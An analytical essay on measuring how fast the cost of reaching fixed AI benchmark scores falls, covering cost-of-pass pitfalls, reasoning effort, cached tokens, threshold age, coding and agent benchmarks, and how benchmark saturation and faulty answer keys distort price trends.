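- DeepSeek-R1 cost $7 per million tokens, for input and output alike. An attempt cost about $0.04 and succeeded 61% of the time, so a correct answer cost 0.04 / 0.61, or about $0.066.
- OpenAI's o1-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. An attempt cost about $0.07 and succeeded 53% of the time, so a correct answer cost 0.07 / 0.53, or about $0.13.

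o1-mini cost less per token than R1 but twice as much per correct answer, mainly because it used about 16,000 tokens per attempt to R1's 6,000.

Dividing average cost per attempt by average success rate makes weak models look cheaper than they are. Llama 3.3 70B, a cheap model without reasoning, cost $0.0011 per attempt and succeeded a third of the time, which works out to a third of a cent per correct answer. But its chance of success varied by question. Erol and colleagues ran each of the 30 questions eight times, and their cost figures imply that Llama never solved 16 of them, so retrying would probably not help with those. The calculation also assumes that checking answers costs nothing.

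Multiple-choice tests add another weakness, because a model that guesses among four options needs, on average, only four cheap attempts per correct answer. When Erol and colleagues had a small model guess on GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was tens of thousands of times lower than any real competitor's. They recommend excluding models that guess, or asking each question several times with the options reordered.

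To track progress over time, Erol and colleagues averaged the cost of the cheapest way to solve each problem in a benchmark, using a human expert where every model failed. From May 2024 to February 2025, this average halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 (a 24.5x fall per year) and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024 (3.2x per year). Both benchmarks test competition mathematics, and the method, period and ten models were the same.

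Neither rate is good evidence about token prices. Erol and colleagues put an expert's fee at $20 per AIME question, and o3-mini with the expert as backup averages $2.03 a question, of which $2.00 comes from the three questions out of 30 that o3-mini can't solve. When they reset the fee to Indian rates, about $4.55, the average dropped to $0.49. The measure falls mostly when a model solves a question that no earlier model could, and hardly at all when tokens get cheaper. Their fitted curve also levels off at a floor, and the halving times describe only the part of the cost above it. The two rates are better evidence of how fast models took over the remaining questions, and they don't measure the same thing as Epoch AI's rates.

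### Checking what a rate counts

If the analyst did not count tokens, a reader can correct the estimate by dividing the fall in price per token by the growth in tokens per task, provided token counts are available for the first and last models in the series. If the price per token falls tenfold while tokens per task grow fourfold, the cost per task falls 2.5-fold.

Token counts are also misleading without prices. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million tokens per attempt at a cost of $234.63, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 210.7 million at a cost of $105.08.

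Cost comparisons also depend on the reasoning setting. Most developers let buyers choose how much effort a model uses, and comparing models at their default settings does not solve the problem because the defaults differ. Moon found that the default is medium effort for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and high effort for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In a small test on five AIME questions, GPT-5.4-mini got four right at both low and high effort, but a call cost 1.0 cents at low effort and 4.1 cents at high.

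Higher effort settings often raise scores very little. Wani and colleagues' figures imply that moving GPT-5.5 from its high to its extra-high setting on GPQA Diamond added 0.3 points for about 1.7 times the tokens. Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents without reasoning can take so many more steps that they cost more than at any other setting. A fair series uses the cheapest setting that reaches the threshold, for both old and new models.

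Cached tokens matter most for agents because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and developers charge much less for text their servers have already processed. In the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% of the tokens at low effort but 27% of the spending, because a cached token cost a tenth as much as a fresh one at Kimi K3's list prices. Charging all input at the full price would make the low-effort runs look 3.4 times as expensive and the maximum-effort runs 4.4 times as expensive.

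Analysts often lack the data to price cached tokens correctly. Gundlach and colleagues ignored them on GPQA Diamond, where they are few and cheap. On SWE-bench Verified, where they make up much of the cost, the team had to apply current cache prices to older models because nobody had archived the old prices. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gives only an upper bound on the cost of Claude, Gemini and GLM models because their usage records show no cached tokens. Cache use also varies by model. On *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of long reasoning chains, the rates for three models differed from one another by at least a factor of ten.

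An error in the cache price cancels out of a decline factor if it affects the first and last models equally, but not if the analyst uses the full price for the first model and the cache price for the last. Over a single year, that mismatch alone could make a flat cost appear to fall by 3x or 4x.

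## Choosing the tasks and their difficulty

Two analysts who count cost the same way can still get different rates because they chose different tasks, or because models had reached one analyst's score threshold long before the other's. The best evidence on both points comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 study, which Roodman and Bye summarise. Its five benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. For each date, the researchers looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached a given score.

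| Group of prices | Fall per quarter | Decline factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13x | 3.3 months |
| Games | 39% to 43% | 7x to 10x | 4.2 to 3.7 months |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16x to 19x | 3.0 to 2.8 months |
| Any threshold, just after a model first reaches it | 66% | 75x | 1.9 months |
| The same threshold two years later | 32% | 4.7x | 5.4 months |

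The halving time varies by about 50% with the kind of task, from 2.8 to 4.2 months, but almost threefold with the age of the threshold.

Task families differ partly because they depend on different kinds of model. Erol and colleagues recalculated the lowest cost of solving each problem while leaving out one class of model at a time. Small, cheap models mattered most for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for hard mathematics. The cost of solving a benchmark can therefore stay flat until developers release the kind of model it needs. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. An estimate from data ending that spring would show a slow decline, while one from data starting then would show a steep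 decline.

### The age of a score threshold

Roodman and Bye say the price of reaching a threshold falls half as fast when the threshold is two years old as when it is new. This is true of the percentage declines, but in logs the slowdown is greater, from 1.08 a quarter to 0.39.

Every sample mixes thresholds of different ages, and the mix changes the average rate of price decline even when prices behave identically. Suppose an analyst averages the log rates of some thresholds that models have just reached and some that they reached two years ago. The average is about 8x a year if 20% of the thresholds are new, 19x if half are, and 43x if 80% are.

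Most samples are weighted towards thresholds that models reached recently, because every threshold contributes its first few months of prices, but only those reached early contribute a second or third year. The weighting is stronger for a benchmark on which models have recently set many records.

The two published rates also give a rough way to judge whether a new threshold is getting cheaper unusually fast. If the log rate falls evenly from 1.08 to 0.39 over two years (an assumption, since the true path could curve), a threshold should get about 37 times cheaper in its first year and average about 19x a year over both years. A faster rate for a new threshold is a reason to look for a special cause. For example, the GPQA Diamond series at GPT-4o's score covers only the first seven months of the threshold's life. Even a steady 75x a year would have cut the price 12-fold in that time, but the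 actual fall was about 60-fold. The threshold's newness therefore explains part of the 900x rate, and Phi 4's low price explains most of the rest.

Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium when its model is the first to reach a performance level, until competition and better technology push the price down. Top-end prices in July 2026 fit this pattern. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* lists Claude Fable 5 at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Sol cost $1.04 per task, about a third as much as Fable 5 and twice as much as GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 55. The price per task that week therefore rose from about 50 cents at 55 points to about three dollars at 60.

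A second explanation, which doesn't involve a premium, is that reasoning models score higher when they work for longer, so a developer can reach a new score early by spending heavily on each question. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes accuracy rising with spending, and the same accuracy then quickly getting cheaper. Under this explanation, the first price is high because the first method is wasteful, and the price drops as soon as a somewhat better model can do the work with fewer tokens.

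Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors could be subsidizing some of the fall in price. He expected the curve to be much flatter if the losses were added back.

The data cannot fully separate the effect of a threshold's age from the effects of its difficulty and date. If a threshold was two years old by the summer of 2026, models had reached it by the summer of 2024, before reasoning models went on sale. Such thresholds are also easier than the new ones, and their prices may be nearer to the minimum cost of reading a question and writing any answer. The slower price decline could therefore be due to the thresholds' easiness as much as their age. The same ambiguity applies to the score bands on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31x a year at the top and 1.7x at the bottom.

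### The 725-fold example

Roodman and Bye's best-known example is the fall from $0.30 to $0.0004 a question at 75% on GPQA Diamond, a rate of about 80x a year. At the study's average of 13x a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold over the same 18 months. Tabarrok (2026) cites both the 13-fold average and the 725-fold example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* without commenting on the gap.

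Part of the gap arises because the example follows a recently reached threshold. Another part may come from the starting point. Roodman and Bye name o3 as the first model and date it to January 31, 2025, but Epoch AI's *o3-mini* page lists that as the release date of the smaller o3-mini. Its *o3* page lists April 16 for o3.

The $0.30 price in the example suggests that the model was o3 rather than o3-mini. On contest mathematics, o3-mini cost Erol and colleagues only about 3 cents a question, although a higher reasoning setting would have cost more.

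The score is also evidence for o3. TechSpot gives the study's GPQA Diamond threshold as 81.25%, and the difference from 75% looks like a correction for guessing. A model that knows the answers to 75% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest would be expected to score 75 + 25/4 = 81.25%. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 scored 82%, just above the threshold. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 77%, so it would have reached a plain 75% threshold before either candidate. The evidence favours o3, which would mean the date is wrong, but it is not conclusive.

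The end point matters as much. At GPT-5.6 Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys 67 output tokens, even if the input is free. After the price cut of July 30, 2026, which Willison recorded, it buys 333. The example therefore almost certainly uses the price after the cut. With the same number of tokens at the launch price, a question would have cost about $0.002, and the cost would have fallen 145-fold.

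| First model | Annual rate with Luna's price after the cut (July 30) | Annual rate with Luna's launch price (July 9) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 31, 2025 | 83x | 32x |
| o3, April 16, 2025 | 167x | 57x |

By the yardstick above, reaching a new threshold should get 70 to 120 times cheaper over the same months, depending on which model starts the series. The 145-fold fall at the launch price is not far above that range. A price cut three weeks after launch accounts for the remaining factor of five.

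In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the core code that runs the company's models, and that this and related work reduced serving costs by 20%. Luna's price fell by 80%, so most of the price cut came from other savings or from a thinner profit margin.

### Coding benchmarks

The five benchmarks in the Epoch AI study do not include programming. On two coding benchmarks with cost records, WeirdML and Aider Polyglot, costs at first appear to fall much faster than 13x a year.

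WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. A model writes code, sees the result and tries again, with five attempts in all. Its developers ran the major models from mid-2023 onwards and tracked the cheapest way to reach each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task. In the summer of 2025, Llama 3.3 70B matched it for about $0.0014 a task, which is about 430 times cheaper, or a fall of 21x a year.

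Aider Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages. Its cost records cover only about a year and omit many of the small models that could reach the lower scores cheaply.

People usually summarize both as showing that the cost of a fixed score halves about every two months, or falls about 64-fold a year. That rate depends heavily on how the line is fitted to the points.

| Method of fitting the line | WeirdML | Aider Polyglot |
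|---|---|---|
| Treat the scatter as error in the price | 2.37 months (33x a year) | 2.43 months (31x a year) |
| Allow for error in both price and date | 1.99 months (65x a year) | 1.41 months (365x a year) |
| Treat the scatter as error in the date | 1.67 months (146x a year) | 1.03 months (3,200x a year) |

The first and last rows are further apart when the fit is looser. Dividing the shorter halving time by the longer gives r², the share of the variation in log cost that a linear trend over time explains. It is about 70% for WeirdML and 42% for Aider Polyglot, so the 3,200x rate mostly reflects scatter.

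Most published price trends, including Epoch AI's 2025 rates, use the method in the first row. With that method, the two coding benchmarks give similar rates of 33x and 31x a year. Both lie between the yardstick's 19x for two years and 37x for one, so we don't need an explanation specific to coding for why prices on these tasks fell faster than 13x.

The WeirdML team applied summer 2025 prices to every model from its release date. This matters little for models with private weights, whose prices rarely change, but it can date a low price too early for open models, because hosts may have charged more at first. The score thresholds also share most of their models, so ten thresholds on one benchmark provide much less than ten independent measurements. WeirdML's tasks are also short and self-contained. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate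 was 4.7x a year, though it is much less certain.

### ARC-AGI and the first price

ARC-AGI is a family of visual puzzles. A model sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, produced one of the most quoted price falls of 2025. Aigazine's *GPT-5.1 delivers 300× cost reduction over o3-preview* gives the two records behind it:

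- OpenAI's o3-preview, on its low setting, scored 75.7% at $200 a task.
- GPT-5.1, on its high reasoning setting, scored 72.8% at $0.674 a task.

That is a 297-fold fall, which took 12 months according to Ghauri (2025), *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year*. The reference figure for a threshold's first year is a 37-fold fall.

The two models' scores differ, so the measured fall in price depends on the threshold. At 75%, GPT-5.1 does not qualify and these two records show no fall in price, but at 72% both models qualify and the price falls by a factor of 297. The lower threshold gives the more sensible answer because three points is a small difference in ability, but the analyst has to choose it after seeing the scores.

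The starting price is also unusual. Ghauri attributes the $200 to brute force, as o3-preview worked through millions of tokens to reach its score. When o3-mini came out on January 31, 2025, it scored 35% on the same puzzles, according to Epoch AI's page for that model, so reaching 72% was still too expensive for most buyers. A record that a developer sets by spending heavily is a real first price, but hardly anyone pays it. Starting the series at the first model that buyers could use in quantity would give a slower and more useful estimate of the rate of price decline.

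### Long tasks for agents

Since 2025 the most closely watched benchmarks have moved from exam questions to long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench as legacy tests. Only an old benchmark has enough history to show a long trend, but by then the people who compare models have stopped relying on it.

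The best cost record that includes agent tasks is based on the Intelligence Index. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* traced the cost per task at fixed levels of the index, when agent tasks made up 34% of it and coding 24%. The post gives three rates of decline. A given level cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. At the measured pace, a hundredfold drop would take about a year. One level fell from $1.22 to $0.022 a task in under six months, a 56-fold drop that would exceed 3,000x a year if it continued.

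The thirtyfold fall over a full year is the most informative figure because it needs no extrapolation. It is close to the yardstick for a threshold's first year, which suggests that work with many steps has not been getting cheaper much more slowly than exam questions. MIRI's estimate for the same index, 73x a year, is higher than both. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports a smaller fall of about 17x, with Luna costing about 6% as much per task as comparable models that were among the best a year earlier. OpenAI has a strong incentive to make the fall look large.

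Three of the steepest cost declines reported in the summer of 2026 may largely reflect the same price cut by one company, so they may not be independent evidence of a very fast trend. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that the cost of GPT-5.4's level of performance fell 13-fold in four months, and attributes the fall to GPT-5.6. Even the 75x annual rate for a new threshold would give only about a fourfold fall in that time. Luna's fivefold price cut also came within CatalystNeuro's six months and just before the end of Roodman and Bye's example.

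Latent Space also covers an earlier period, using ratings based on people's votes between chatbots. By that measure, the price of GPT-4-level performance fell 1,000-fold in 18 months, or 100x a year. The newsletter wondered at the time whether this was a one-time gain from fixing early inefficiencies. It now thinks it was not, because prices kept falling steeply over the next 18 months.

The hardest agent benchmarks have no price history. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a test in eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. No price exists for a score that no model reaches, so these tasks cannot enter a threshold study until some model succeeds. Their first recorded price will then probably be high and fall quickly. CatalystNeuro's index level followed the same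 course, since no model had reached it at any price a year earlier.

GDPx also shows that a low score does not always mean low ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost points on cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks because the tasks triggered their safety filters. In those fields, the cheapest model above a threshold may simply be the cheapest one that will answer. A price series could then drop suddenly when a developer loosens a filter, with no change in technology.

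Even a broad benchmark covers only selected parts of the economy. Kan and colleagues picked fields where they expect the best models to earn the most, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. That is reasonable for tracking the best models, but a rate of price decline measured on such a benchmark would be little help in estimating the cost of automating an insurance office.

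### Work that is hard to grade

Nearly all of these benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade or that graders can score against a fixed list. Developers need such tasks for training too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. Tasks with checkable answers therefore get the most training effort and supply most of the measurements.

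Model training and benchmark building share suppliers. Kan and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in specialist benchmarks to start-ups that build practice environments for reinforcement learning. They built GDPx with 14 specialist data companies. A test can measure real skill and still favour the kinds of work that developers have trained their models to do.

If developers train more heavily on some tasks, prices should fall faster on those tasks. In Roodman and Bye's data, prices did fall faster for mathematics than for games. Ease of grading alone cannot explain the difference, because chess puzzles are as easy to grade as mathematics problems and their prices fell more slowly. Training effort is a better explanation. Mathematics is valuable practice for reasoning in general, while few customers pay for chess, so developers have more reason to train on mathematics. In Epoch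 AI's tests, o3 solved 98% of the hardest MATH problems and 37% of the chess puzzles. The comparison suggests that work developers neglect gets cheaper more slowly, though two task families are thin evidence, and neither is open-ended.

For open-ended work, the cost of the model is only part of the total cost. A reader called Mira, responding to Roodman and Bye, noted that the benchmark price omits the cost of retries, the software around the model, a checker, and the person who signs off on the result. Mira expected the price of completed work to fall much more slowly than 13x a year.

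*Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026), a guide for companies that choose between models, offers a formula that makes this concrete. Leaving out a term for lost customer trust, which is hard to measure, the cost of a request is

cost = tokens + (chance of failure × cost of a retry) + (chance of handing over to a person × cost of that person's time).

A hypothetical task uses $1.00 of tokens, with a 20% chance of needing a $1.00 retry and a 10% chance of needing $10 of a person's time. Its expected cost is $1.00 + $0.20 + $1.00, or $2.20. If tokens become 13 times cheaper in a year and nothing else changes, the expected cost halves to $0.08 + $0.02 + $1.00, or about $1.10. If tokens become 13 times cheaper again the next year, the expected cost falls by only about 8%, because the person's time is already most of it.

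Further progress has to come from reliability. If the chance of a handover had dropped from 10% to 5% in the first year, the task would have cost about $0.59, a 3.7-fold fall. Benchmark prices do not capture this, because a model that reaches a 75% threshold still fails a quarter of the questions, and the price of a fixed score excludes the cost of finding out which ones. Zhu, using market-wide prices, found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling because models used more tokens.

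Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, but consider the numbers reasonably representative, if not exact. The data give this some support. Prices fell by at least 7x a year in every task family they studied, including games that developers have little commercial reason to train on. The price of reaching a threshold on the Intelligence Index, which has a large share of agent tasks, fell at a similar pace after adjusting for the threshold's age.

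There is also at least one example from ordinary work that nobody designed as a test. CatalystNeuro wanted to know how often scientists reuse the datasets in a public archive, so it needed a model to read about ten thousand papers and answer one question about each. In March 2026 a full pass would have cost several thousand dollars. By August the price had fallen well over tenfold, to a little over a hundred dollars, with a model as capable as the best ones of the spring.

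The job still resembles a benchmark in the way that matters most for cost, because each paper gets a short answer that a person can check against the text, and a few mistakes in ten thousand do little harm. For such work, the benchmark rate is a fair guide to what a buyer will pay. If a person has to read everything before anyone relies on it, as with a legal opinion or an engineering design, the 13x rate applies only to the cost of the tokens.

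## When scores near a benchmark's ceiling

When nearly every model succeeds on a benchmark, its price history is misleading, because an analyst who sets a threshold near the top can't tell whether two models with similar scores are similarly capable.

### Why the top score is below 100%

The highest attainable score, or ceiling, is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* lists wrong labels, ambiguous questions, logical inconsistencies and formatting errors that make a grader reject correct answers. Tests for agents have further faults, such as incomplete descriptions of the software environment. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that human checkers can't reliably catch these faults, and presents an AI agent that audits tasks one at a time.

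Even the most familiar tests contain errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an audit by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran twelve models on 5,406 questions and found 63 wrong keys, about 1.2% of the total. That is probably an undercount, because comparing models' answers with the key tends to miss questions on which the models disagree or share the key's mistake.

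FrontierMath had far more errors than its developers first thought. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the error rate at 7% and allowed for 10% to be safe. A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

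If a third of the problems in the old version had no attainable correct answer, its ceiling was about 67%, rather than the 90% implied by a 10% error rate. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three easier tiers. That is about 75% of the solvable problems if the ceiling was 67%, and 56% if it was 90%.

### What a small gap can hide

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with nearly equal scores can differ widely in ability. The test has 544 simple prompts in families of four related ones. The five best models score 96% to 98% on single attempts, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when a model must succeed every time to pass a family. Twelve representative models, including cheaper, faster ones, all score at least 98.5% on a lenient measure that needs only one success in four, but range from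 18.6% to 92.4% on the strict one. A price study that used the lenient measure would treat the cheapest of the twelve as a substitute for the best.

The logit of a score Y, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), is the natural log of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so it gives more weight to small gaps near the top. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while moving from 89% to 99% adds 2.5 because wrong answers fall from 11% to 1%.

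Gundlach and colleagues use logits for two reasons. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they can't follow a straight line for long. Earlier research found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as training computation grows, and the logit turns that curve into a straight line, which a regression can fit.

The ordinary logit assumes a ceiling of 100%. If the true ceiling is C, the formula for a score Y becomes ln(Y/(C − Y)). Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, so C is 95%, and two models score 92% and 94%.

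| Scale | Model at 92% | Model at 94% | Gap | A gap of the same size starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 92 | 94 | 2 points | 50% to 52% |
| Logit with a ceiling of 100% | 2.44 | 2.75 | 0.31 | 50% to 58% |
| Logit with a ceiling of 95% | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.12 | 50% to 73% |

Of every 95 sound questions, the weaker model misses three and the stronger one misses one, so the weaker model makes three times as many real mistakes.

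This can greatly inflate a decline factor. Suppose the 94% model costs $1.00 per task, and a year later the 92% model costs $0.02. Treating the models as equally capable gives a 50x decline. Suppose also that an analyst estimates, from mid-range scores where the two logit scales nearly agree, that each extra logit of ability multiplies the price by ten. On the ordinary logit scale, the cheaper model's lower ability then accounts for a twofold price difference, which leaves a decline of about 25x. On the rescaled logit scale, it accounts for a 13-fold difference, which leaves 3.8x.

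The 3.8x figure isn't reliable either. At 94%, one more wrong answer per hundred questions lowers the rescaled logit by 0.7, and one more right answer makes it infinite because the score reaches the assumed ceiling. The assumed ceiling can also be wrong, as a 90% ceiling for FrontierMath would have been in late 2025. It is better to set the threshold lower, where the choice of scale hardly matters.

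### Old thresholds and missing ones

A threshold far below the ceiling can distort the rate in the other direction. SNIPS is an old test in which a model sorts requests to a smart-home assistant into seven categories. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that 32 of 41 openly available models scored above 80% on it. These included a model with half a billion parameters, which scored 85%, and the older BLOOM-7B, which scored 91%. Both did very badly on the test suite as a whole.

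When almost every model passes, the cheapest-model rule compares only the smallest models on sale, and their prices are close to a floor. Suppose a hosting company charges 2 cents per million tokens for its smallest model, and half of that covers costs that don't depend on the model, such as billing and idle machines. A new model that needs a tenth of the computation lowers the price only to 1.1 cents, a cut of less than half. The lowest price for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond barely moved between May and December 2024, and it may have reached a floor of this kind.

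Prices can fall quickly even at a low score threshold. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how many errors AI systems find in economics papers that evaluate policies. The best model found 99% of the errors, but they tracked prices at much lower detection rates. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the price of finding a fifth fell more than 400-fold in eight months.

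Saturation also removes the newest abilities from the sample, because nobody can set a threshold above the ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Even if newer models are much better, any later price on those tests is only the price of matching Astra or a weaker model. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes the same problem with the evaluation group METR's Time Horizon suite, a set of tasks that measures the length of the jobs AI can complete.

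Once scores near a benchmark's ceiling and models stop setting records, a study that turns each record score into a threshold adds no new thresholds, and its existing ones age. Since prices fall fastest just after models first reach a threshold, the study's average rate of price decline drops even if the price of new abilities is falling as fast as ever.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, or 97.6%.

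The denominator changed because Epoch AI revised the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, which left 41 after setting aside two public examples. If all 19 faulty problems were impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about three fifths of that. Part of the jump to 97.6% therefore probably comes from the revision.

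Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records earlier changes. In November 2025 the team gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because models kept running out, and reran only a selection of recent strong models. In January 2026 it fixed two more problems and, for one of them, retested only the models that had scored above 10%.

These changes matter more for prices than for scores. A model that had hit the old token limit could now use up to ten times as many tokens on a problem, so its cost per task could rise even at the same price per token. An analyst who combined runs from before and after November would be comparing costs under different rules.

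With so few problems, the top of the scale is also very coarse. If Astra had missed one more problem, its logit would have been 2.97 instead of 3.69. That difference of 0.72 is slightly more than Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a year's progress at equal cost on GPQA Diamond.

### Measuring the loss of precision

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the gap between a benchmark's best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance alone could produce. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the observed gap divided by its standard error. The index approaches 1 as the top models become impossible to tell apart. They classify 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated and find that saturation is more common among older ones.

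The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for judging a single one. To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best score on a 198-question exam is 94% and the fifth-best is 92%, the index is 0.96, which they label very high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it is 0.54, or moderate. When they made the same change in a sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label, although their order barely changed.

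Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer an economic model of why a fixed benchmark loses precision. Simplified, it is

score = true quality + bias + noise/B,

where B is the benchmark's validity. Each question adds to B, and adds most when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models. A question that has become too easy adds little, and so does one that developers have trained their models to answer. As models improve, B falls and the noise term grows. If B halves, a typical error of 2 points becomes 4, and more cheap models reach a threshold by luck.

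The model is a theoretical argument and doesn't estimate how quickly real benchmarks lose precision. It also treats the problem only as growing noise, although the random error in the raw score shrinks as a test saturates. On 198 questions, that error is about 3.6 points for a score of 50% and 1.7 points for 94%. The uncertainty about ability grows because each point covers a wider range of it.

### Replacing a saturated test

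The obvious remedy is a harder test. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated and recommends that designers drop at least one feature of older benchmarks: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or the requirement that human experts do better than AI.

Esposito and Zhang expect replacement questions to get more expensive because few experts can write them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a way around this in mathematics, a test of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Nobody has to know the answers, because a model must submit a proof that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems, and volunteers and researchers had already translated 50 of them into Lean. The method only works in fields where a program can check the result.

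GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and four other leading models solved none. Akhtar and colleagues' index for these results is 0.78, which counts as high saturation, even though nearly every problem remained unsolved. They use the term "stagnation" for equal scores clustered far from the ceiling, and note that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

The new test can't continue Tier 4's price series. Each attempt has a budget of $300 and 72 hours, whereas Tier 4 had a limit of a million tokens. Models that got middling scores on Tier 4 would probably score zero on the Erdős problems, so no threshold on one test corresponds to a threshold on the other. By October 29, Epoch AI had also recorded solutions by people or AI to 17 of the problems, and later models may have seen those solutions in training.

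Another remedy is to give each model questions suited to its ability. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow this from adaptive exams in education. They assume that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They estimated a and b from the answers of 102 models. Their program then repeatedly picks the question that will reveal most about the model under test, usually one it has about an even chance of getting right. Questions with wrong keys tend to have a low a, so the program rarely picks them.

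With ten questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between how long a model had trained and its measured ability rose from 0.48 to 0.76. Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on models partway through training, which are much weaker than finished ones, and no choice of questions can measure ability far above the hardest question available. The method also complicates pricing because strong models get harder questions and use more tokens, so the cost of a run no longer refers to a fixed set of tasks. An analyst would have to choose an ability threshold, find the models above it, and price them on a common set of questions.

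Retiring a test ends its price series, and newer tests don't last long. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of hard Korean questions, reports that leading models passed 80% on earlier Korean benchmarks within about 25 weeks of release. A series that short mostly covers the early period when prices fall fast.

An analyst can join two price series if at least one model has a useful score on both tests. If the price of matching that model falls tenfold on the old test before the switch and fourfold on the new test afterwards, the combined fall is 40-fold. Dividing the first price on the old test by the last price on the new one would be meaningless, because the tasks differ in length. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a more general way to combine many tests into one scale.

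### Checking whether a threshold is usable

A threshold is usable if a better model could score reliably higher and a guessing model would score reliably lower. Two scores on the same test differ reliably when they are about three standard errors apart, so a threshold T should satisfy

guessing score + 3 × SE ≤ T ≤ ceiling − 3 × SE,

where SE is √(T(1 − T)/n) for a test of n questions. If an audit exists, the ceiling is 100% minus the share of questions with wrong keys. In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing such audits under the name Benchmark Reviews, as Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports. Where there is no audit, a cautious analyst can use the best score any model has reached.

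GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and random guessing would get about 25% of them right. If the benchmark's ceiling is 95%, usable thresholds run from about 35% to 88%. The 81.25% threshold used in the 725-fold example is within that range. GPT-4's score of 33%, the threshold used for Epoch AI's 40x rate, is slightly too low because a model could come close to it by guessing. Tier 4 has 41 problems, so its highest usable threshold is about 82% even if every answer key is correct.

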